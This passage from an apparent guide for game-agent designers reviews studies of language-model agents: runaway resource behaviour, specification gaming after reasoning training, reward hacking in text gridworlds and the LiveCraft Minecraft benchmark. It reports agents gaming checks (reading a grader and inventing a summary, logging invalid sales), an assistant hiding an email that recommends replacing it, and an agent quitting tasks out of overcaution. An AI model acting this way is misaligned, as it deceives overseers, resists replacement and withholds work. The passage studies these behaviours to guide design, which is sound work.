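With two such quantities, each with its own target of 100, the models often let one grow far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second quantity until it was 227 above its target. In another, it added larger and larger amounts, reaching 325 units in a single step. By then the quantity was almost 11,000 above its target, so the model was earning 325 points for the units it added but losing more than 100,000 because the quantity was too high.

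In a different task, the model had to keep two totals growing in balance. At each step it divided up to 10 units between them, with shrinking rewards for each total and a penalty for letting them grow apart. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all 10 units to the first total from step 11 on. By the end, it was gaining about 1 point per step for growth and losing 460 for imbalance. A hint that balance was necessary improved the results, but some runs still failed.

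Pihlakas and Kuriakose point out that this isn't specification gaming, because the behaviour they wanted would also have earned the most reward. The models saw every reward and penalty in text and still went wrong. One proposed explanation is that a model starts copying the pattern of its earlier actions instead of responding to the current numbers. This could also explain the behaviour of Andrzejewski's diamond agent, since it too saw a list of its recent actions.

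*BioBlue* gives selected runs and no overall failure rates, so its examples show that runaway behaviour can happen but not how often. Both models were small and are now old. A designer can still use the same test by asking an agent to maintain two stocks for several hours and recording both throughout. A short test could miss the problem, since many runs went well for dozens of steps before failing.

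### How reasoning training affects gaming

To see whether earlier reinforcement learning makes models more likely to game a task, researchers need to compare the same model before and after that training. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, did this with eight settings, none of them a game:

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
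|---|---|
| Customer service | Sharing a rating link less often with angry customers than with friendly ones |
| Data entry | Making up an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a replacement for the assistant |
| Sales | Logging an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| Coding, easy problems | Passing every test, including one that is wrong |
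| Coding, hard problems | The same, with harder problems |
| Multiple choice, known score | Picking a wrong answer that the grader favours |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Picking a bad action that earns a high reward |

In each of the four pairs of models tested, the second model came from further training the first with reinforcement learning meant to improve its reasoning. The second model gamed the tasks more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. With increases of that size, a model that had gamed 10% of tasks would game between 13% and 27%.

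After reasoning training, cheating increased by an average of 301% in the coding settings, which include data entry, and 43% in the others. The models had trained largely on mathematics and code, so they may have learned similar tricks during training. But greater skill probably explains part of the increase, because some models previously could not get far enough in the data-entry task to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had no access to the training records, so they could not tell how much of the increase came from exploits being rewarded in training and how much from reasoning itself.

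Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models in that test gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error.

Simple changes to the instructions reduced gaming. When the researchers told models to skip any data-entry task they could not do, the rate of made-up answers fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, where it fell to 7%. Naming the exploit and forbidding it brought gaming in the sales setting close to zero. Both changes worked less well on coding, and the second requires the designer to anticipate the exploit.

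These results matter most for game agents that know how a program will score them. They matter less when a player just asks for wood, because the request mentions no score. In one data-entry run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format, and invented a summary of an article that didn't exist. A designer who plans to check results automatically should prevent the agent from accessing the checking program. The instruction should also say what to do if the task can't be completed. For example, it could tell an agent sent to fence in two sheep to report back if it finds none.

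### Safety gridworlds in text

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of small grid games, into text for language models. Some of these games have both an observed reward, which an agent can train on, and a hidden score for how well the agent does what the designers wanted.

In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track. It earns observed reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, but it can also step back and forth on one arrow. The average results over 50-step episodes were:

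| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |

GPT-5-mini got stuck going back and forth on one arrow, which Çağatan and Zhao describe as reward hacking. That seems too strong, since the model probably just failed to work out what to do. Except in the run with a stated goal, the instructions gave the model only the grid, its own symbol and the four possible moves, without stating an objective or mentioning reward. GPT-5-mini also earned less observed reward than the model that completed laps.

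A good hidden score can also be misleading. In another game, the agent is not supposed to avoid a tile that may shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect.

The training experiments are better evidence about reward because the models in them learned from it. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). In Boat Race, the two largest learned to go back and forth, ending with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a failure to explore, since the models never tried a full lap. But the laps in the table earned only about 24, so even if the models had found them, switching to laps would have increased their reward only slightly.

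Another game's reward had a flaw described in the section on penalties. The agent lost 1 point per step while looking for a goal on an island, and stepping into water ended the episode. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, because dying quickly lost fewer points than wandering. The largest model learned to reach the goal in one training run but not in others. A language model's general knowledge therefore doesn't prevent it from learning the wrong behavior from a badly set step penalty once training begins.

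### How well current models play

An agent can follow an instruction badly because it misunderstands the goal or because it can't play well enough. In November 2026, *LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues) measured the second problem by testing four agent systems on eight stages of Minecraft survival, from gathering wood to fighting the dragon. The game kept running while the models thought, and a separate program that the agents could not see checked their progress.

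The agents played through three interfaces. The first gave them only screenshots, a keyboard and a mouse. The second replaced these with text descriptions and simple commands, such as mining a block. The third added routines for finding paths, collecting materials in bulk and fighting the dragon, as well as information about blocks hidden from view. The table gives the average percentage of checkpoints reached, with one run per stage:

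| System | Screen, keyboard and mouse | Simple commands | Automated routines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.3 | 51.2 | 98.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.7 | 48.0 | 95.5 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 12.8 | 35.0 | 94.2 |
| GPT-6-astra | 11.5 | 28.6 | 80.6 |

No system finished a stage using the screen alone. On average, 14 to 44 seconds of game time passed between actions, long enough for a zombie to attack. Pausing the game while the models generated their next action roughly halved the overall death rate per hour of game time, but the agents still finished no stage from the screen. In a separate ten-hour test that began with an empty inventory, only one run defeated the dragon. That run used Claude Opus 5.5 with the automated routines and a paused clock.

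GPT-6-astra scored low mainly because it gave up, ending all 16 of its screen-based stage runs with at least half of the two hours left. After two fatal falls on a separate obstacle map, it reported, "I stopped rather than risk the remaining three lives." Deaths did not reduce the score in *LiveCraft*, so continuing would have put little of its score at risk. An agent can evidently be too cautious even without a death penalty, and a designer who wants it to keep trying should tell it how much dying matters.

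The automated routines make an agent far more capable, but they also let it act on blocks it has never seen, as in the tree-house story. *LiveCraft* awards points for checkpoints and subtracts nothing for damage, so an agent could score 100 on a stage after wrecking someone's house. A designer who uses such tools on a shared server should save a copy of the world before each test and compare it with the world afterwards.
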